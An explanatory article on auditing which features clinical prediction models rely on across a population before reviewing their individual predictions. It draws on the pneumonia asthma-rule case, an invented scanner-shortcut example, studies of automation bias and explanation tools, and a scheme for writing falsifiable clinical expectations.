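# Checking whether a clinical model relies on clinically meaningful features before reviewing its individual predictions

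## What the check is, and the pneumonia model that showed the need for it

A clinical model is a program that turns patient data into a risk, a diagnosis or a recommendation. Its features are the pieces of information it receives or extracts, such as age, a laboratory value, a word in a note or a region of an image. Checking a model's feature reliance means finding out which features drive its predictions across a whole patient population, and in which direction, and comparing the result with medical knowledge. Developers and hospitals can do this before any clinician looks at predictions for individual patients. The check is useful because a model can score well on test data while relying on something with no clinical meaning, such as the scanner that took the image, or on a pattern that is real in the data but will not hold once clinicians act on it.

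An often-retold example of a pattern that was real but dangerous to use comes from the United States in the mid-1990s. The Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh wanted to identify patients with pneumonia whom doctors could safely treat at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe a model intended for physicians who were unsure whether a patient needed a hospital bed. Home treatment was also much cheaper. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, put the 1994 cost at $7,517 for a hospital case and at most $421 for a home case.

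The project's main data were the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died in hospital. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used eight methods to build models from the records of 9,847 of these patients, then tested the models on the other 4,352. One method was logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted values. Another was a neural network, which passes the features through layers of weighted sums and had about 600 weights. A third was a rule learner, which searches the records for if-then rules. One of its rules predicted survival for any patient younger than 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5.

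### The asthma rule

The rule learner also produced an unexpected rule, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks, describes this in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). The team took the rule to the project's doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. After thinking it over, the doctors said the pattern was probably true.

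In their explanation, doctors regard asthma as dangerous in a patient with pneumonia, so they admit these patients at once, often directly to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and tend to seek help sooner. Early and aggressive treatment works so well that patients with asthma die at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The records showed which patients had asthma and which survived, but the models did not receive data on the treatment that connected the two, so an algorithm trained to predict survival will associate asthma with survival.

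Testing could not expose the problem because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same care. A model that lowered the predicted risk for asthma was therefore more accurate on them than a model that did not. The model would cause harm only when doctors used its predictions to decide whom to send home. They would see a low risk score for a patient with asthma and send the patient home without the treatment that had lowered the risk for earlier patients with asthma.

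The researchers knew that their data had this weakness in general. All the patients in the main database had been in hospital, so a model could learn only who survives with hospital care. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption they needed, that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They added that the ideal remedy, a trial that assigned patients to home or hospital at random, would be unethical. The project's later work on a second database also relied on this assumption, although that database included patients treated at home. There the models predicted "dire outcomes", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. At one threshold the best network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, and five of those 394 (1.3%)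 had a dire outcome. The rate was 1.8% among the 280 patients whom doctors treated at home. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how those patients would have fared without hospital care.

The doctors' explanation of the asthma pattern is plausible, but they inferred it after the fact, and care may explain only part of the pattern. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported on a cohort of patients admitted during a pandemic, not all of them with pneumonia. Those with asthma were about half as likely as the others to die or need intensive care (11.2% against 19.8%). When the researchers adjusted for early admission and steroid treatment, the odds ratio moved only from 0.51 to 0.55, so most of the advantage remained unexplained. The pneumonia model would still be dangerous if hospital treatment explained only part of the low death rate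 among patients with asthma, because that rate would still be poor evidence that they would be safe at home.

The rule was accurate, since pneumonia patients with asthma do die less often under ordinary care. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths to set money aside should therefore use a model that lowers the risk for asthma. The same model is unfit for deciding whom to admit. A check of feature reliance must therefore start from a stated use, because relying on a feature in the same way can be right for one decision and harmful for another.

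### Why the project turned down its most accurate model

The neural network was the most accurate candidate. Caruana, Lou and colleagues later reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that it reached an AUC of 0.86 on one of the datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

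The team nevertheless judged the network too risky for real patients and went forward with logistic regression. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the network had surely learned it from the same records. They could think of several ways to fix that fault, such as retraining without the patients with asthma, deleting the asthma feature, or relabeling those patients as deaths. They rejected the network because nobody could tell what else was wrong with it. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnancy. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive unusually aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and might have advised doctors to send them home. The team could have spotted a rule about pregnancy by reading the rule learner's output, but not by inspecting the network's 600 weights.

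The logistic regression model also wrongly lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, because its weight for asthma was negative. But anyone could see that weight and change it to zero or a positive value.

The loss in accuracy was probably smaller than the gap between the two AUCs. Those figures appear to come from Cooper and colleagues' study of dire outcomes, which reports 0.863 and 0.774. In that study, the rule learner, which produces rules people can read, scored 0.851. Logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 training patients and fell to 0.774 only when the training set grew to 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. On the larger database, the network scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression, and Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight methods were within one percentage point of each other. Simple scores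 were also a realistic alternative. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) presents a rule, derived from data on 14,199 inpatients, that sorts patients into five classes.

The fault lay in the data rather than in the network's opacity, and the researchers had foreseen that treatment would distort the outcomes in hospital records. But they could not tell from this general knowledge which patients were in danger. The readable rule revealed only one such group. Two decades later, Caruana and others fitted a readable additive model to the same records and found that a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The rule learner had not revealed this, so it was reasonable to worry about unknown faults.

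### Terms

Logistic regression is a convenient place to define what the check measures, because everything in it is visible. If *p* is the predicted probability of death, the model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* is a feature and each *b* its weight. Let the asthma feature be 1 for patients with a history of asthma and 0 for everyone else. A negative weight *b* then multiplies the predicted odds of death by the same factor, *e* to the power *b*, for every patient with asthma.

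**Global reliance** is how much, and in what direction, a model's predictions depend on a feature across a whole patient population. Here the weight gives the direction and size of the effect on each patient who has asthma, but global reliance also depends on how many patients have it. A feature that affects the predictions for one patient in fifty can look negligible in a population average and still put those patients at risk.

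A **local explanation** describes why the model made its prediction for one patient. In logistic regression, it can be the list of products *bx* for that patient. The asthma product is zero for a patient without asthma, so a reader could review any number of explanations for such patients without finding the fault.

A **shortcut** is a feature that predicts the label (the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict) in the available data but is not a sign of the condition and may fail to predict the label elsewhere. The make of a scanner is a clear example. Asthma is a less clear one, since it is a disease that does affect pneumonia. As a marker of *low* risk, however, it was a shortcut because it reflected treatment that was missing from the model's inputs, and it would have stopped predicting low risk as soon as the treatment stopped.

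A **care-process feature** records what clinicians did or suspected rather than the patient's physiology. Admission to intensive care is one example, and the absence of a test can be another. In the later additive model, patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors seldom order the test for patients who look well. This is hard to confirm because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

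**Leakage** is information in the input that would not exist yet, or would already give the answer away, when the prediction is needed. The second pneumonia database contained each patient's length of stay and total hospital cost. Both are strong indicators of how ill the patient was, but neither exists when a doctor is deciding on admission, so the researchers kept them out of the inputs. Laboratory results were harder to classify. For the main database, the abstracters had recorded the most abnormal findings of the first 48 hours in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues judged that an emergency physician would typically have all 47 of the findings they used. Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell, in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, worked on the same database but counted 35 laboratory results as unavailable until after admission. They trained the network to predict such results as extra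 outputs instead of using them as inputs. Two groups within one project thus made different judgments about which findings would be available in time, which suggests how easily leakage can occur when nobody has fixed the exact moment of prediction.

### Three questions and an order of work

The pneumonia case shows the difference between three questions that people often confuse: whether a model is accurate, what it relies on, and whether a particular prediction is right. The network was accurate on the test patients, but the team could learn nothing from that about its reliance on asthma, because those patients had received the same care as the training patients.

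A single prediction also can't show whether the model relies on clinically meaningful features. Suppose the model gives a low risk to a 30-year-old woman with asthma, a normal temperature and normal blood pressure. A doctor may well agree, since she is young and her signs are good, and she may well recover. But the model has still lowered her risk because she has asthma, and doing the same for a sicker patient with asthma would endanger that patient. Conversely, a model that relies on all the right features will still be wrong about some patients.

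Local explanations can be correct without showing how a model behaves overall. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with nearly 4,000 features, and describe two patients to whom it gave almost the same high risk, about 0.93. The largest contributions came from the number of earlier hospital stays for one patient, and from cancer drugs and the medicines given with them for the other. Each explanation is informative about its patient but does not show how the model treats features that happen not to matter for that person.

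Clinicians and developers begin by writing clinical expectations, which state how a feature should or should not affect the predictions. For the pneumonia model, one expectation would be that a history of asthma must not lower the predicted risk when the prediction will guide the choice between home and hospital. They write these before anyone inspects the model, because people are good at explaining a pattern once they have seen it. The Pittsburgh doctors found a convincing reason for the asthma rule by thinking about it at a meeting. They recognized from it that the rule was dangerous, but a team that wanted to keep its model could as easily have found the same reason reassuring.

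Next they measure the model's global reliance on the features named in the expectations and look for strong reliance on any others. They can see this directly in a readable model, but for a neural network they have to estimate it from the network's inputs and outputs or from its internal workings. These estimates can be wrong, so the estimation method also needs testing, usually by planting a known flaw in a model or its data and checking whether the method finds it.

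The team needs this check before it can decide whether to use the model, repair it, restrict it to certain patients or decisions, or withdraw it. Case review, in which a clinician inspects predictions one patient at a time, comes after that decision. It is suited to catching a prediction that does not fit an individual patient. A reviewer who sees the asthma patients one by one, each with a plausible score, is unlikely to notice that the model has misclassified the whole group.

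## Why reviewing predictions one by one misses a fault in the whole model

Clinicians can miss a fault such as the asthma rule even after reading many predictions alongside the patients' records. One reason is that a single case often does not contain evidence of the fault, as simple arithmetic shows. Clinicians who see a model's answer also tend to shift their judgment toward it, although the results of the dozen or so experiments on this tendency do not all agree.

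### An invented model that uses only the scanner

Suppose a hospital has a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays and receives the type of scanner as one of its inputs. Staff wheel portable scanners to patients who are too ill to leave their beds, while other patients go to a fixed scanner in the X-ray department. The model makes no use of the lungs at all. It calls pneumonia whenever the scan came from a portable machine, and nobody knows this. The hospital tests it on 1,000 patients (all the numbers are made up):

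| Scanner | Patients | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Model's call | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 400 | 300 | 100 | Pneumonia | 300 |
| Fixed | 600 | 60 | 540 | No pneumonia | 540 |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 | 640 | | 840 |

The model is right for 84% of patients. It correctly classifies 300 of the 360 people with pneumonia (83%) and 540 of the 640 without it (84%), so its accuracy looks balanced across the two groups.

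Suppose a clinician reviews 20 of these predictions, chosen at random, and knows each patient's true diagnosis. She will find about three errors. A typical false alarm is a very sick patient in bed whose lungs are full of fluid from heart failure, and a typical miss is a mild pneumonia in someone who walked to the X-ray department. A careful junior doctor makes the same mistakes. The other 17 or so predictions are right, and each gives her a little more reason to trust the model.

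An accurate local explanation would show in the first case that the model relied on the scanner. But the reviewer would have to treat this reliance as disqualifying even when the prediction was correct, and comparing correct predictions with errors would not help her. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025), a checklist for judging explanations of clinical models, warns that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. Here they are identical, since the scanner accounts for all 840 correct predictions and all 160 errors.

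The reviewer could also sort the cases by scanner. Patients who need a portable scan are more likely to have pneumonia, so even a sound model with the same error rates as the faulty one would predict pneumonia for about two thirds of the portable scans. The faulty model predicts it for all of them. To see the difference, she has to compare a fair number of cases, which means studying the population rather than reviewing patients one at a time.

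The hospital then moves the model to a ward where every scan is portable and 20% of patients have pneumonia. The model predicts pneumonia for every patient and is right 20% of the time. Predicting "no pneumonia" for every patient would be right 80% of the time.

The team could have exposed the fault before the move by changing only the scanner entry in the same 1,000 records and running the model again. All 1,000 predictions would have flipped, whereas the predictions of a model that used only the lungs would have stayed the same. The test requires neither a second hospital nor knowledge of who had pneumonia. Real image models can identify the scanner from the image itself, which makes the scanner information harder to change without altering anything else.

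### What clinicians did with a deliberately biased model

The explanation did name the scanner, and a defender of case review could argue that an alert clinician would have seen the problem and stopped. Regulators have hoped for something similar. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomized trial that comes close to testing this.

Researchers recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, of whom 457 completed at least one case. Each case was a written vignette of a patient with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They assessed two cases unaided, three with predictions from a standard model and three with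 predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image to which a model's output is most sensitive.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. It gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its saliency maps highlighted bone, which thins with age, instead of lung. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this by the following number of percentage points:

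| | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore does not rule out some benefit, but even the top of that interval falls well short of the full loss. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it while looking at a map that highlighted the skeleton. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The trial scored participants' diagnoses, not their suspicions, so some may have found the map odd and still moved toward the model's answer.

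### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favor an automated system's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The bias may not be limited to advice from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert.

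In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade that helps decide the patient's next steps. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

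| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes and the most experienced group's average of more than 15 years in practice come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Experience helped, but the five readers in that group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The table compares readings under good and bad advice, so the gap includes any help from the good advice as well as the harm from the bad.

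Real clinical models have improved a great deal since these two experiments and now make fewer mistakes than the systems used in them, but that improvement doesn't show how well clinicians catch the remaining mistakes.

### Newer trials of wrong advice

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each. A language model had drafted the cases and recommendations, and a physician had checked them. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. After every case, the participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost ten points, so they soon had good reason to be wary. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), compared with 84% of the correct ones (568 of 680), so they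 could tell the two apart to some degree.

Participants rated their trust in the recommendations before they learned the answer. On a seven-point scale, they rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones, yet acceptance stayed high. These are group averages, and Choudhury and colleagues do not claim that the same people doubted a recommendation and then accepted it. The study was also a small pilot. Its participants came from a paid online panel that reported its members' professions, which the researchers did not verify, and nurses do not ordinarily make such diagnoses alone.

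Physicians trained to use AI also fared badly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. The group offered language model advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than the group offered error-free advice. Sánchez points out that the trial could not measure whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

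Reviewers can also be misled when a model fails to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the system had failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the system to 39% with it. The study had few readers, and the researchers had deliberately included many errors in the test set, but the drop matters for case review because reviewers usually spend their time on what a model has flagged.

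### Do better explanations rescue the reviewer?

The saliency maps in the Michigan trial were crude, and a clearer kind of explanation might do more. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested one in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head, 65 images at each of three stages. At the first stage they worked alone and were off by 23.5 days on average. At the second they saw the model's estimate, and the error fell to 15.7 days. At the third they also saw which parts of the image resembled parts of earlier images of known age, and the error was 14.3 days, a further improvement that could easily be due to chance.

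The effect of explanations varied widely between participants. Six of the ten improved, two of them by about seven days, while four got worse, two of them by more than four days. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit. One participant found the explanations so off-putting that they stopped looking at the model's predictions. The model alone was off by only 9.4 days, so even the assisted clinicians would have done better by copying it. However, sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, and nobody had trained these participants to judge age by eye, so they had less knowledge of their own for checking the model than a reviewer would usually have.

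He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, studied eight doctors setting insulin doses for hospital patients. In the study's 40 main cases, the doctors' doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the model's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The improvement from 1.01 to 0.89 was not statistically significant. For ten cases, the researchers then made the explanations meaningless by shuffling them, so that each feature was shown with another feature's contribution, without telling anyone.

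The system's benefit shrank and in places reversed, most of all among the junior doctors. He and colleagues fairly conclude that poor explanations can do harm, but the result can also be read another way. Their benefit score combines the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence, so a doctor who rightly became less confident after noticing an absurd explanation could also score lower. With eight doctors and ten cases, the study cannot distinguish harm from good reviewing.

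Increased confidence is the more consistent finding. In the insulin study, confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 without help to 7.79 with the model's dose and 8.49 with the explanation. Nicolson and colleagues also saw it rise at each stage. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) found that when radiology residents changed their confidence but not their reading after seeing AI output, the main reason was that they trusted the system over their own first judgment. A review process can therefore make reviewers more confident in a model even if none of them has examined it more closely.

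Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of image models. Explanations that mark influential regions, such as saliency maps, improved clinicians' opinion of a system more often than they clearly improved decisions. Explanations based on examples or medical concepts did better in several studies, although the ultrasound explanations were example-based and gave no reliable gain. Much of this evidence is weak. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, which would include the insulin study, while the ultrasound study had just enough clinicians to avoid that rating.

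### Reviewers who held their ground

Not every experiment finds that clinicians follow an AI system's advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether the skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant. The dermatologists answered first, then saw advice from a supposed AI system and could revise their answers. They knew that the system was about 80% accurate, and its advice was wrong for five of the 24 images.

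The dermatologists mostly ignored the advice. When they had been right and the advice was wrong, they kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%). When they had been wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point, and these dermatologists lost more by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice.

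This is evidence against the claim that clinicians simply defer to AI. Still, on the images with wrong advice, the dermatologists' accuracy fell from 51% before they saw the advice to 44% afterward. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its advice both when it was right and when it was wrong, so raising or lowering everyone's trust would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

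Two differences might explain why the dermatologists resisted the advice when the nurses and physicians in the vignette pilot so often did not. The dermatologists were specialists working within their own field, with 15 years' experience on average. They also committed to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas the pilot's participants saw the case and the recommendation together. Neither study varied these factors to test their effect.

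Other results suggest that whether reviewers catch a wrong prediction depends largely on their own knowledge. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. For the scans with these false markings, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the markings but only seven with them. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot with 50 general practitioners, found that only 10% correctly rejected a wrong AI diagnosis of a skin lesion, and that those who knew some dermatology did better.

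Case review therefore helps when the reviewer has independent information. A doctor who has listened to the patient's chest, or has a heart scan that the model never received, can overrule a mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia. Review also helps when predictions are easy to check. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI does well in breast screening, where the system marks a spot and the radiologist looks at it. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomized nearly 106,000 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and specificity was the same in both groups.

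But a reviewer can correct every error without finding out what is wrong with the model. In the scanner example, a perfect reviewer at the first hospital would correct all 160 mistakes and still have no reason to think that the model ignored the lungs. On the portable-only ward, she would overrule four in five predictions and soon give up on the model. She would discover the fault only after the model was in use there, and only because she had the true answer for every patient, which would leave her little need for the model.

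### From vignettes to wards

None of the experiments with deliberately wrong advice followed real patients, so they don't show how often automation bias leads to harm. The advice was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, in 12 of 40 suggestions in the mammography test and more than half in the nurse-dominant pilot. Reviewers might be more likely to miss rarer errors. But someone who uses the same tool for a year may learn where it goes wrong, and these studies lasted a few sessions at most.

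Vignettes also remove much of the information a reviewer would normally use. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* notes that in its simulated cases, nobody could examine the patient or notice a change in the skin or an unusual response. Participants also rushed. A clinician at the bedside has more independent information than a survey participant and more to lose from a mistake, and may well resist bad advice better. But they may also be tired and have 30 other patients. The results may not carry over between specialties either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) notes that nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning.

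These studies mainly scored clinicians' answers to individual cases. They also did not test whether someone who had seen a long run of predictions could work out that the model was faulty and should be withdrawn. The argument against relying on case review to find a faulty model rests mostly on the arithmetic in the scanner example. Automation bias makes the problem worse, but the problem would exist without it.

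The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was 0.63, it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The test did not identify which features were to blame, but it exposed a failure of the whole model that had gone unrecognized in routine use. Sánchez observes that clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not judge the model across a population. The missed episodes were even harder to notice because they produced no alert to review.

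## What counts as clinically meaningful, and how to write expectations that can fail

A feature is clinically meaningful for a given use if there is a reason, apart from the model's own data, to expect its relationship with the outcome to hold once clinicians act on the predictions. In a model that predicts death from pneumonia, blood oxygen meets this standard because a shortage of oxygen harms patients in every hospital. The make of the scanner doesn't meet it, because replacing a scanner has no effect on patients' lungs.

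### Four kinds of feature

A clinician would expect a model that predicts pneumonia deaths to rely mainly on signs of the disease, such as breathing rate and confusion, and on features that indicate how well the patient can withstand it, such as age and chronic heart failure.

Other features reflect how staff or equipment recorded the data, such as the make of a scanner, the version of the record software, or the number a database stores when nobody took a measurement. They can predict an outcome only while hospitals keep recording the same kinds of patient in the same way.

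A postcode, a type of insurance or a preferred language can stand in for a social group. Such features predict outcomes because groups differ in their exposure to illness and their access to care, and developers sometimes include group membership on purpose. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) analyzes PREDICT, a model that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The model includes ethnicity and, with all other risk factors equal, gives Māori women an event rate 48% higher than European women. When the decision is about preventive treatment, using ethnicity can bring more help to Māori patients. If a model ranked candidates for scarce surgery by expected survival, the same information could count against them, so the right expectation for such a feature depends on the decision.

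Care-process features, which record what clinicians did or suspected, are easy to mistake for signs of disease because they track illness closely. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the anesthesiologists' scale, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. A model could therefore estimate how ill patients were from how often they were tested, without using the results.

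One entry in a patient's record can carry several kinds of information, so you can't tell which kind a feature is from its name alone. The value of a white blood cell count can be a sign of infection, but its presence in the record shows that a doctor ordered the test, and its time stamp shows when.

### When the timing of a test predicts more than its result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the results and the timing of laboratory tests predict three-year survival. They studied 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. For each of 272 tests, they built some models that used the result and others that used the hour and weekday of the test, along with the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind, if there was one. Every model also included age, sex and race.

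For 233 of the 272 tests, simply having the test ordered was associated with survival. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely for the other 22, which included the cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine checkups. Timing can also have a strong effect, because doctors seldom test anyone's blood at 4 a.m. unless they are worried. Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 p.m.

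Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests in which either one helped (68%). That figure comes from patients with two tests, and much of it is due to the interval between them. When the models received only one test, the result, or its flag as high or low, was the best single predictor for 126 tests, and the hour or weekday was the best for 118. Agniel and colleagues also deliberately kept their models simple, with one kind of test at a time, so a model with dozens of features might depend less on timing. Some of the effect may be biological, since certain laboratory values vary over the day.

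Agniel and colleagues do not recommend deleting such features. They treat the 4 a.m. order as a record of the doctor's experience and intuition, which often appears nowhere else in the data. Relying on it may be reasonable in research or in forecasting costs. But if a model is meant to tell a doctor whether to worry, a prediction based on the 4 a.m. order partly reflects the doctor's own worry. Such a model may also work only where doctors have the same habits, and Agniel and colleagues warn that even a fuller model of this kind might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied.

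### Six forms of expectation

A remark such as "the model should use sensible features" cannot fail, because no result would clearly contradict it. A testable expectation names the feature, the patients and the decision, and specifies in advance what result would refute it. Suppose an emergency department wants a model that predicts death from pneumonia, to help doctors choose between home and hospital. Its clinicians might write the following six expectations, in which the exact limits are only illustrations:

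| Form | Expectation | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of effect | With all else unchanged, lower blood oxygen does not lower the predicted risk | Lowering the oxygen entry cuts the risk by over 1 percentage point in more than 1% of patients |
| Shape or threshold | Risk is lowest at a normal white blood cell count and higher on both sides | The average predicted risk at a very low or very high count is no higher than at a normal one |
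| Relative weight | Vital signs matter more than the hour and weekday of arrival | Scrambling the hour and weekday costs at least as much accuracy as scrambling the vital signs |
| Absence of effect | Type of insurance does not affect the predicted risk | Changing only the insurance entry moves any patient's risk by over half a percentage point |
| Availability at prediction time | Every input exists when the doctor decides on admission | Any input has a time stamp later than the decision |
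| Stability under irrelevant change | Extracting the same records again after a software upgrade leaves the advice unchanged | More than 1% of patients switch between "home" and "hospital" |

The expected shape of an effect needs its own statement because many measurements are dangerous at both extremes. In the Boston data, 94.3% of patients with a normal white blood cell count survived, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. It would be wrong to expect risk simply to rise with the count. For age, a team could write that predicted risk must not jump at any birthday or fall in extreme old age. Caruana warns in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that jumps in risk at round numbers almost always come from human behavior or policy rather than biology, and his pneumonia model needed a correction for patients over 100.

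Each of the six statements is either a requirement or a belief. The one about insurance is a requirement. The team may keep it even if insurance does predict death, because it does not want insurance to influence who gets a bed. The one about white blood cells is a belief, and it could be mistaken. Labeling each statement when writing it helps the team know how to respond if it fails, because a failed requirement counts against the model, while a failed belief needs investigation.

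An expectation's limits matter as much as its wording, because without them a team could count a trivial change as a failure or dismiss a large one as noise.

### Why the statements must come before the results

People more readily accept explanations that confirm what they already believe, a tendency called confirmation bias. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the known hazards of explanation tools and recommends training users to resist it. Writing down expectations before seeing the model's explanations takes less effort than training and prevents reviewers from fitting their expectations to the results.

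PREDICT shows what can happen in the other order. Its developers fitted separate versions for women and men, using data from 401,752 patients in total. For each feature, the model multiplies a baseline event rate by a hazard ratio, so a hazard ratio of 1.10 means a rate 10% higher. Merry and colleagues annotated each of the model's 12 features. An annotation consists of the name of a part of the model, a claim about what that part does, and the evidence for the claim. For age, the claim is that each additional year raises the risk by 7–8%, and the evidence is a hazard ratio of 1.078 for women and 1.070 for men.

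This is a good format for an expectation because a claim with numbers can fail, and two of the published claims do. The annotation for smoking puts the extra risk of ex-smokers at 15–25%, but the hazard ratios beside it are 1.09 and 1.08, which means 8–9%. The annotation for diabetes gives a hazard ratio of about 2.0 at age 40 and 1.4 at age 70. In the version for women, the weights listed in the same annotation imply

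hazard ratio = exp(0.544 − 0.0223 × (age − 56.1))

which comes to about 2.5 at age 40 and 1.3 at age 70. Merry and colleagues drafted the annotations with generative AI tools and then checked them by hand, and both slips survived. A vaguer claim, that diabetes matters less with age, would have hidden the second one.

The annotations for medicines have a different weakness. Each is plausible, but together they could explain a positive effect, a negative one or none. In the model, patients on blood pressure drugs have a 34–40% higher event rate, which the annotation attributes to doctors prescribing these drugs to people already at risk. Patients on cholesterol-lowering drugs have a rate about 5% lower, which is not clearly different from no effect. The annotation for these offers two possible reasons: effective treatment may have canceled out the extra risk, or the study may have lacked statistical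 power. If someone had written beforehand that every cardiovascular drug would mark higher risk, the result for cholesterol drugs would have refuted that and given the team something to investigate.

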